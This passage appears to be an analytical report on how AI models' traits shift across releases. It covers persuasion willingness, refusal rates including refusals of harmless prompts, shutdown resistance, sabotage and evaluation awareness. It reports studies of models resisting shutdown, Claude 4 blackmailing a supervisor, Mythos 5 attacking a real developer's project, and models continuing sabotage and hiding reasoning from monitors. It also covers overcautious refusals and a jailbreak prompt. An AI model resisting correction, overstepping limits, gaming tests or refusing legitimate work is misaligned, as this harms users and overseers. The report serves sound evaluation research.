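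The size of OpenAI's improvement depends on which earlier model GPT-5.1 is compared with. GPT-4o attempted persuasion in a majority of these cases, so the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is steep. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, already refused almost all of them, which left little room for improvement. Anthropic's fall from about 30% for Claude Opus 4 to near zero for Opus 4.5 is easier to interpret, because both models belong to the same tier. The new GPT and Claude models also declined 15 to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to undermine human control of AI, while earlier models almost never declined them.

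The Gemini results do not form a trend. FAR.AI tested successive endpoints from the first preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025, to Gemini 3 Pro, and the attempt rate rose and fell sharply from one to the next. Compliance fell between two of the smaller Flash models. Gemini 2.0 Flash complied almost always, while Gemini 3 Flash complied much less often than Gemini 3 Pro. Testing only two of these endpoints could have shown a large improvement or a large decline, depending on which two were chosen.

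Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion in about 90% of the most harmful cases at low reasoning effort and about 25% at high effort. Because 25% is lower than the 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the apparent decline in safety depends on which settings a researcher compares. Effort made no difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, which stayed near zero. The wording of the prompt mattered less. Gemini 3 Pro still complied in 75% of cases when the researchers removed a line describing the task as research and another urging the model to try its hardest.

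### Did Gemini 3 Pro also become more effective?

Google tested both quantities before it released Gemini 3 Pro, though on ordinary public issues rather than extreme ones. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the new model used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not its instructions mentioned them. A trial with 610 people found no statistically significant difference in how much the two models changed beliefs or behavior.

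Kowal and colleagues object that the trial was too small to detect a difference. They point out that on one measure, the estimated odds that a participant would switch sides were more than twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro as for its predecessor, with error bars that covered almost the whole chart. They conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely more effective at persuading people as well as more willing to try. The evidence that it is more effective is weak, because an estimate that uncertain could easily have come out the other way.

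Suppose 15% of people who start out opposed to a position switch sides after talking to the old version, and 25% switch after talking to the new one. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 250 opposed participants per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only half of all participants start out opposed, the trial would need about 500 per version, plus a control group.

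Google later ran a far larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It tested only that model, so it can't show whether persuasiveness changed from earlier versions.

The study shows that a version can use more manipulative tactics without persuading more people. On public policy, Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when given only a goal, yet the two groups of participants changed their beliefs and behavior about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes in belief, possibly because the model turned to them when a participant resisted. A developer therefore can't use the frequency of manipulative tactics to measure persuasive effect, or the reverse.

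### What selection by users could change

Selection by users is more likely to act on a model's persuasive effect than on its willingness to persuade, and it would probably do so indirectly. Users in an A/B test don't report whether a model has changed their minds, and they may not know. But if the qualities that make an answer convincing also earn it a good rating, persuasive candidates could still win, and persuasive effect would rise as a correlated response.

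Detailed information may be one such quality. Users may well like answers full of facts, and these were also the most persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials. But Chen, Kalla and Le found no link between citing sources or numbers and changing people's minds. In their conversations, models changed opinions less when they argued with people directly or hedged. If users also dislike contradiction and vague answers, selecting for approval would favor a more persuasive style. Nobody has yet measured how user ratings relate to persuasive effect across candidate versions.

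The more persuasive of the two GPT-4o releases dates from late March 2025. So does GG, the somewhat sycophantic release that OpenAI went back to in April when it withdrew GG's successor. If they are the same release, OpenAI returned to a version that was more persuasive and less accurate than the August 2024 release, for reasons unrelated to persuasion. This is suggestive, but it would not show that selection had raised persuasiveness in the first place, because OpenAI has published no persuasion scores for the candidates it rejected.

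Selection for user approval might also reduce how often a model tries to change a user's mind without being asked, since many people would rather hear that they are right. Successive versions could then challenge users less often but be more convincing when they do. A trial that instructs every model to persuade would detect only the increase in persuasiveness.

A business that uses a model to sell products or raise donations could select for persuasiveness directly by comparing the results of two versions and keeping the better one. The reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' study selected among individual replies in a similar way. It increased the persuasiveness of AI companies' models less, perhaps because their replies varied less. Selection among versions also has less effect when the versions differ little.

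User selection probably has little effect on willingness to persuade on extreme topics, because so few ordinary conversations involve such requests. That willingness could still rise as a side effect if a developer favored candidates that refuse less in general. Safety training and safety gates affect it more directly, and they would explain why it fell to near zero in GPT and Claude but not in Gemini. Google judges whether a model has reached its manipulation threshold mainly by the manipulation's effect, so a rise in manipulative tactics alone did not stop the release of Gemini 3 Pro.

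Google also tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development. If it published each version's scores for persuasive effect and use of manipulative tactics, and said which version it had released, outsiders could calculate the selection differential for both traits.

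## Refusal rates across versions

Developers want a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A single refusal rate combines refusals of both, so it can stay level while the rate for each changes. On general tests, recent models from the leading developers refuse most clearly harmful requests and few harmless ones. Results are less clear in specialist fields. On one set of biology prompts, for example, refusals of harmless requests more than doubled between two successive versions of Claude Opus.

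### Two kinds of refusal

Suppose researchers give two versions of a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10 | 30 |
| Overall refusal rate | 50% | 50% |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The overall rate hasn't changed, but the new version refuses fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. It is 1 for a model that makes no mistakes and 0 for one that refuses both kinds equally often. A version that refused 60% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones would also score 0.40, so researchers should report both rates alongside J.

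The overall refusal rate also depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If that share were 1%, the old version would refuse 10.8% of all requests and the new version 30.4%.

Combining both kinds of error into one accuracy score causes similar problems. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents proceed with an action when they should and hold back when they shouldn't. Proceeding is correct in 56 of its 106 scenarios, so a system that always proceeds scores 52.8%. The models tested held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, but proceeded in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

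### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In their comparison of the March and June 2023 snapshots, Chen and colleagues also asked each model 100 sensitive questions that it should not answer directly, and labeled the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. The researchers then added a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. It told the model to play an amoral chatbot. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, and GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times.

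These figures cover only refusals that developers want. An opinion survey in the same study provides a rough measure of unwanted refusals. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 questions from public opinion polls in March but 22.1% in June, when it sometimes replied that it had no personal opinions. Some developers would consider that reply appropriate, but the questions were harmless. GPT-4 therefore became more reluctant to answer in general, and GPT-3.5 became slightly less reluctant.

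The increase in GPT-4's refusals may not have lasted. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, labeled refusals in real conversations with GPT-4 snapshots from March 2023, November 2023 and January 2024. On the riskiest tenth of prompts, the refusal rate rose and then partly fell. Users did not send the same prompts to each snapshot, so this is weaker evidence than a test with fixed prompts.

### Successive system cards

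A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards cover both kinds of refusal and usually include new tests of earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) compares Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4 on English prompts. For the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic tested in six languages, and Opus 4.1's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0.08% to 0.13% although the model had not changed. The English results are more comparable across the two cards, since Opus 4.1 scored almost the same in both.

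| Version (English prompts) | Safe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27% | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.59% | 0.17% |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, unsafe responses fell by about 23 per 1,000 harmful requests, while unnecessary refusals rose by about one per 1,000 harmless requests. The difference in unnecessary refusals between Opus 4 and 4.1 is within the margin of error, but the later rise exceeds it in the six-language results. Anthropic found that when Opus 4.5 reasoned at length, it sometimes became too cautious about legitimate questions on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

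Anthropic described both tests as "nearing saturation", meaning that scores had little room left to improve. Its February 2026 system card lists harder versions of both, so their results would have to start a new series. In later cards, the direction of change depends on the subject. On cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. On general requests, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models.

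### Public benchmarks on new models

XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench is a larger benchmark of the same kind, with a hard subset of 1,319 prompts. In August 2026, Jordan ran both benchmarks and StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, on six models (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other developers agreed that it was one.

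| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 94.9% |

XSTest is now too easy to show much further improvement, but OR-Bench-Hard still separates the models. These six models do not form a series because they differ in size and developer. They do provide a baseline for testing their successors.

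The table counts only refusals that the model wrote. Anthropic also runs a filter that can stop a request before the model finishes answering. For Opus 5, the filter blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 16.3% of the StrongREJECT prompts. Including these blocks raises Opus 5's rates to 23.6% and 97.1%, so the model no longer looks like the most permissive of the six. If a developer adjusted such a filter between releases, the refusal rate could change while the model stayed the same. Researchers should record blocked requests separately.

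Refusals of harmless biology prompts rose sharply between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 protein-design prompts, with each task written in three forms: one involving a harmless human protein, one a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one a "dual-use" target such as a regulated toxin. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 refused 32.9%, 33.3% and 76.6% of the harmless prompts. All three refused every dual-use prompt, so Youden's J, here the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, fell from 0.67 to 0.23 with Opus 4.7. Over five runs per prompt, Opus 4.7 usually refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 usually answered, and the reverse never occurred. Such a one-sided change is very unlikely to be due to chance.

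What changed is less clear. Of the Claude refusals, 99.8% fell under the same reason, so Weidener and colleagues suspect a filter or a few standard refusal templates. J is also an imperfect measure here, because the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research and refusing them is not always right. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of harmless requests in this test and 0.23% in Anthropic's own six-language test.

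A model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to its J. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of the 19 models (0.79) but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, 94.6%, but refused harmless prompts almost as often as dual-use ones.

In other comparisons, refusal rates show no common direction. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) instructed 16 openly available models to adopt various personas and tested them on tasks such as judging whether a text was offensive. Unnecessary refusals became less common in newer Llama and Qwen models but more common in Gemma 2. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than their predecessors, Pixtral models slightly less, and the newer Qwen model more.

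### Refusals on political speech

Political requests are harder to score because people disagree about which ones a model should refuse. SpeechMap, a public tracker, prompts models to write contentious speech and records whether they comply fully, evade the request or refuse. In April 2025, the news site dev.ua reported SpeechMap's finding that OpenAI's models had become less likely to comply with political prompts over time. The GPT-4.1 models were a little more permissive than their immediate predecessors, but less permissive than one of OpenAI's 2024 releases.

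Developers can change these scores without retraining a model. After Grok 4 Fast scored poorly, xAI edited the model's system prompt and asked for a retest. According to SpeechMap, the reasoning version's score rose from 77.5% to 94.1%, and the non-reasoning version's rose from 77.9% to 97.9%. Mistral 3 Large then took first place with 98.1%, ahead of Grok 4 with 98%. SpeechMap has also replaced its judge model, so its earlier and later scores may not be directly comparable.

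Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built another tracker, AI Watchman, which they describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. It covers more than 400 social issues and follows OpenAI's moderation system separately from its chat models, which helps researchers tell a change in a filter from a change in a model.

Refusals also vary with the government a user wants to criticize. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), researchers asked ten commercial models for critical flyers and poems, among other things. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. PBS reported that the gap appeared even when the user was in Australia. If a tracker changed its list of countries between versions, that change alone could therefore create an apparent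 trend in refusals.

### When developers replace refusals with partial answers

OpenAI changed how its models refuse in August 2025, when it introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this works poorly when the intent is unclear. In an example from OpenAI's blog post on the method, a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display might be planning a celebration or building a bomb.

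In safe-completion training, OpenAI judges the model's answer instead of the user, and rewards the model for being as helpful as possible without giving details that OpenAI's safety policy prohibits. In its tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5's reasoning model was safer than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, especially on dual-use prompts. GPT-5's model was also much more helpful, and its safety failures were less severe.

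The change makes older refusal measures misleading. Suppose an old version refuses 60 of 100 dual-use requests and answers the other 40 in full. Its successor refuses 20, gives a safe partial answer to 50 and answers 30 in full. A classifier that recognizes only flat refusals would show a fall from 60% to 20%, even though the share of requests not answered in full rose from 60% to 70%.

Researchers can avoid this mistake by scoring full answers, partial answers and refusals separately, then checking whether each answer contains harmful details. Across all the models in RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 20.0% on harmless prompts under a strict definition, and 38.0% when they also counted partial answers as refusals.

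Classifiers that search for standard refusal phrases are even less reliable. In Jordan's tests, such a classifier put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the classifier found 7.0% and the judges found 11.5%, because that model worded its refusals more conversationally. A new version could therefore appear to refuse less only because it words its refusals differently.

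Some evasions look like full answers. The Future of Free Speech, a research organization, reports that when Princeton researchers asked models for social media posts opposing a viewpoint, some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. A refusal classifier would count those posts as compliance.

### Opposing pressures

Users often dislike refusals. Kireyev compared conversations in which the same model refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 groups with precise enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. Many of the users were enthusiasts and testers, so the effect might differ in a consumer product. Kireyev also cites an analysis of votes on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. Models won 36% of comparisons in general, but only 8% when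 they refused on ethical grounds.

Regulators, the press and business customers push developers toward more refusals, because a harmful answer can lead to a fine, a scandal or a lost contract. Such events are rare but damaging, so their effect on release decisions is harder to measure than the effect of losing a few users.

If pressure from users dominated, refusals of both harmful and harmless requests should become less common, especially in consumer chatbots. If fear of harmful answers dominated, both should become more common. If both pressures were strong, the result would depend on whether a developer can train models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If it can, unnecessary refusals should fall while refusals of harmful requests stay common. If it can't, stabilizing selection should push its models toward a middle refusal rate.

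Each of the first three patterns fits some of the data. GPT-5 improved on o3 in both safety and helpfulness, as we would expect if developers faced strong pressure from both sides and could satisfy both. Opus 4.7's refusals in biology fit a fear of harmful answers, which is plausible in a field where misuse could be catastrophic and few ordinary users would notice the refusals. The change to Grok's system prompt fits pressure against refusals, although it came from a public tracker rather than an A/B test.

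Refusal rates show little sign of converging on a middle value. In RefusalBench, models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on the same prompts. XSTest scores are close together, partly because they are all near zero. Both sets of results are single snapshots, so neither shows whether the differences between developers are shrinking.

None of these patterns shows that developers chose between finished candidates by how often they refused. Safe completions came from a new training method, and xAI changed only a prompt. A developer that dislikes a candidate's refusal rate can often adjust it with a filter or a system prompt instead of choosing another candidate. Selection at launch may therefore affect refusal rates less than it affects traits that are harder to adjust after training.

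## Self-preservation across versions

It is unclear whether newer models show more or less self-preservation than older ones. In the best-known shutdown test, one added instruction cut some models' resistance from about 90% of runs to almost none, so a small change in a test can outweigh any difference between versions. Newer models also recognize tests more often, which may make them behave better during testing.

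### What counts as self-preservation

Self-preservation here means only the actions a model takes to avoid shutdown, replacement or retraining. Its statements about its future are a separate measure, because a model might resist shutdown after saying it doesn't mind, or comply after saying it would rather keep running.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, distinguishes complying with a shutdown request from not trying to prevent the shutdown. A model fails to comply if it keeps working after the request, and it tries to prevent the shutdown if it threatens the person planning it. Threats are stronger evidence of self-preservation, since a model may keep working only because it misread the request.

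Researchers should also score self-preservation separately from related traits, such as protecting other models. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on research in which models used deception to try to keep other models from being shut down. A model could do that without ever acting to protect itself.

### How wording changes the results

Most tests of self-preservation put a model's task in conflict with its shutdown or replacement. In a test by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, thirteen models worked through a list of math problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

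According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they told it to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task, and to 2% when they told it that this instruction took priority over every other one.

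There is no sign of a trend from o3 to GPT-5. Both models resisted in about nine out of ten runs without the instruction and almost never with it.

The wording also determines which differences a test can detect. The three models have similar rates without an instruction, when all are near the maximum, and under the strongest instruction, when Grok 4's rate is also near zero. Grok 4 differs from the other two only under the intermediate wordings, so a series of shutdown tests should range from no instruction to the strongest one.

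### Is the model following its task?

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers argued that ambiguous instructions explained Palisade's results better than self-preservation did, as BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* recounts. The models were told to solve the problems and, as Thorstad points out, had no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt that work.

The DeepMind team tested this explanation on three leading models. Resistance disappeared when they used the strengthened shutdown request and explained how to carry it out. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more when given that reason. However, giving the reason also made it clearer that the shutdown was intentional, so the result doesn't completely separate the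 two accounts.

Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for Grok 4, which resisted in two-thirds of runs even after the researchers had said that the shutdown mattered more than the task. But Grok 4 may have been pursuing the task rather than its own survival. A model can't finish most tasks after a shutdown, so staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes this precise. Under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the results it expects without a shutdown to those it expects with one will reliably act to prevent the shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. A developer could try to train a model for which that assumption is false.

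The reason a model resists shutdown matters for tracking self-preservation across versions, even if it makes little difference to someone who needs to turn the model off. A developer that trains agents to be more persistent could raise the rate of resistance in Palisade's test without making them any more inclined to protect themselves. Researchers could check for this by also requesting a shutdown after the model has finished its task. If a new version resists more often only while work remains, persistence is the likelier explanation. If it also resists more often afterwards, the task can't explain the change.

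### Is the model playing a role?

Anthropic's agentic misalignment test of June 2025 used a more elaborate story. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) says that each model could read a fictional company's emails and act on them. In many cases, models acted against the company and against their possible replacement, sometimes through blackmail. In the version Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

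The objection is that the emails contain both a threat and a way to stop it, as a thriller would, so a network trained to continue text may just be continuing the plot. This could well be true of some runs, but it would be reassuring only if models behaved differently when the people involved were real.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project while describing the people involved as "personas".

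Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 acknowledged, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added an explicit order not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

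Nobody had threatened Mythos 5 with a shutdown, so the incident is not evidence of self-preservation. But it weakens the role-playing defense, because a model that treats real people as characters can still harm them. It also shows why interviews are a poor substitute for behavioral tests. If a model can describe an attack as harmful and carry it out anyway, its answers about shutdown may not predict what it would do when facing one.

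Rerunning Anthropic's blackmail scenario on later models also risks contamination, because it was widely publicized and may be in their training data. A lower blackmail rate would be stronger evidence of a behavioral change if it also appeared in held-out scenarios with the same conflict but different characters.

### Replacement and sabotage

A better way to isolate self-preservation is to run the same scenario with and without a threat of replacement. A model that sabotages work for some other reason should do so in both conditions, so the difference in sabotage between them is what to track across versions. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) varied this threat, among other factors, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested whether models would sabotage research. They found no confirmed sabotage with or without the threat. They also compared their scenarios with data from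 real deployments to check how realistic the scenarios were.

UK AISI warned that capable models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might miss such attempts. A later round added a test in which a model takes over work where sabotage has already begun. According to UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 actively continued the sabotage 3% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, and Mythos Preview 7%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are models of the same tier. However, UK AISI urges caution because evaluation awareness is increasing and the tests cover few kinds of misbehavior. The models may also have continued the sabotage out of inertia rather than to protect themselves.

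### Evaluation awareness

After the Mythos 5 incident, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, running each exercise two to five times. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The exercises measure whether models stay within the limits of a task, not whether they resist shutdown, but they show how a model's awareness that a test is simulated can distort comparisons across releases.

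| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |

The attack rate fell in newer Claude models and rose in newer GPT models. Awareness complicates both trends, in opposite ways.

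Newer Claude models suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. A model that suspects this has a reason to behave well, so the test may underestimate how often it would attack elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement after Mythos 5 to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

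GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that its surroundings were simulated. A model that believes this may attack because it thinks nobody can be hurt, so the test may overestimate how often it would attack real people. The attacks still went beyond the model's instructions, and the Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to be reassured by a model's belief that its targets are simulated. Researchers should record suspicion of an alignment test separately from belief in a simulation, because the two bias results in opposite directions and a single "awareness" score would combine them.

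A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but when it stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. Claude Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, which may have lowered its rate. Shutdown tests can have the same problem, because a model that can't find a way to resist gets the same score as one that accepts the shutdown.

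### How researchers estimate awareness

Researchers usually check whether a model suspects a test by reading its reasoning or by asking it afterwards what the exercise was for, and the two methods can give very different results. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it an open-ended question about the exercise's purpose, 45% of its answers identified the exercise as an alignment test.

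The 2% figure is probably too low, because a model may recognize a test without writing it down. The 45% figure may be too high, because the question itself may prompt a suspicion that played no part in the model's earlier actions. Using both methods on every version at least shows whether the two figures move in the same direction.

Estimates based on reasoning may also become less reliable over time. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and can avoid incriminating itself in its reasoning. If newer models reveal less of what influences them, the share of runs that mention a test could fall even as models recognize tests more often.

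Models sometimes reason that they may be in a simulation during real work, too. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, as Järviniemi and colleagues note. Against this baseline, a rate of 1% in a test would hardly differ from ordinary use, whereas a rate of 89% shows that the test was unconvincing.

### When two tests disagree

OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show the opposite trend from UK AISI's. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorized targets. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In UK AISI's exercises, the rate rose from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

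The tests differ in their scenarios and in what they count as a violation, so both results could be correct. GPT-6 Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of failure OpenAI tested for without becoming more careful in general. It may also have recognized one test more readily than the other. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that explained which evaluations it had built after training and said that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI advises readers to consider such results together with its findings on evaluation awareness. In the card, it also tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's reasoning discusses how someone will grade or reward it.

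The next release shows why that advice matters. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations, according to system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). If models behave better when they recognize a test, similar scores could hide a decline in how they behave when they don't.

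### Reporting a trait alongside awareness

A new version might behave identically to the old one except that it recognizes tests more often. The simplest way to account for this is to report the trait separately for runs in which the model recognized the test and runs in which it did not.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs recognized as tests | 10% | 80% |
| Resistance in recognized runs | 2% | 2% |
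| Resistance in other runs | 20% | 20% |
| Resistance overall | 18.2% | 5.6% |

Overall resistance falls by more than two-thirds, but the separate rates show that the models have not become more willing to shut down in situations they take to be real.

Runs that a model recognizes as tests also provide less information about its behavior outside tests. If a model never resists in 300 independent runs, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its true rate of resistance is about 1%. If it recognized 240 of those runs as tests, only the other 60 provide much information about its behavior outside tests, and the upper limit rises to about 5%. Both limits would be higher if some runs repeated the same scenarios.

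Separate rates don't prove that recognizing a test changed the model's behavior, because the scenarios that are easiest to recognize may also offer the crudest temptations, which the model might have declined anyway. To test this, researchers can write a more realistic and a more artificial form of each scenario, keeping the conflict the same, and assign the forms at random. If the artificial form increases recognition and reduces resistance, recognition probably affects the score. Repeating the test on each version would show whether the effect is growing.

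A useful report would give the overall rate for each wording, both awareness estimates, the rates with and without recognition, and the number of runs behind each figure. It should also include how often the model tried to resist and failed, so readers can distinguish inability to resist from acceptance.

### Could launch gates or the market reward it?

Resisting shutdown in a test does not help a version stay in service, because the shutdown is fictional and developers who notice the resistance have a reason to reject the candidate. It is less clear how often developers look for it. The alignment chapter of GPT-6 Astra's system card has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and metagaming, but none devoted to shutdown or replacement. Resistance could still increase across versions as a correlated response, in which selection for one trait also increases another that tends to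 occur with it.

Persistence is the most likely link between what developers want and resistance to shutdown. Developers want agents that finish long tasks despite obstacles, and a shutdown is such an obstacle. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, though they consider their evidence fairly indirect. If so, the effect came from training rather than selection. Selection could add to it if developers also chose among finished candidates by how many tasks each completed, and if the most persistent candidates were the most resistant to shutdown. A developer could test this by measuring persistence and shutdown resistance in every candidate.

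A release gate designed to block self-preservation could instead select for evaluation awareness. If the two versions in the table were rival candidates, a developer that compared only their overall self-preservation rates would choose the one that recognizes tests more often. After several releases chosen this way, measured self-preservation would fall and evaluation awareness would rise, even though the models would behave the same as before when they don't suspect a test. Newer Claude models fit both trends, but so would models that had learned to behave better and had also become better at spotting tests.

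Users seldom see how a model responds to a shutdown, so they can hardly choose between models on that basis. They can want a particular version to stay, as many users of GPT-4o did when OpenAI moved to retire it, but a version that stays in service for that reason has done nothing to avoid shutdown. Its success would favor whatever made people attached to it, and would favor self-preservation only if the two traits tended to occur in the same candidates.

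## Telling a trend from random change

Most published series of model versions are too short to show whether a trait is trending. A score can rise over several releases by chance, and collecting more responses from the same few versions does little to rule that out. Detecting a trend depends on the number of versions and how much the trait usually changes from one to the next.

### Counting versions, not responses

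The most common error is to treat every response as separate evidence about a trend. Keough's audit of Gemini covered 8,830 responses, but from only eight models in three generations. To compare the generations, Keough ranked all the responses by sycophancy score and tested whether some generations ranked higher than others. The p-value was below 0.001, meaning that if the generations did not differ, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries.

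That is good evidence that these particular models differ, but not of a trend, because three generations provide only two steps between generations. When the models had no special instructions, the average score rose by 0.74 points and then fell by 0.63. The average step is 0.055 points, with a standard error (the typical error of an estimate) of about 0.69.

Keough also found that the rise in Gemini 2.5 appeared in all 1,000 random resamples of the responses. This kind of resampling shows how the result might have varied with other responses from the same eight models, but not how it would have varied if Google had trained eight different ones.

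The evidence looks weaker when each model counts as one observation. The three Gemini 2.5 models had the highest scores of the eight models on demands for praise, and the same rank test on the eight model averages gives a p-value of 0.025. That p-value is probably too low, because models of the same generation share much of their training and because demands for praise showed the clearest change.

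### Three models of a series

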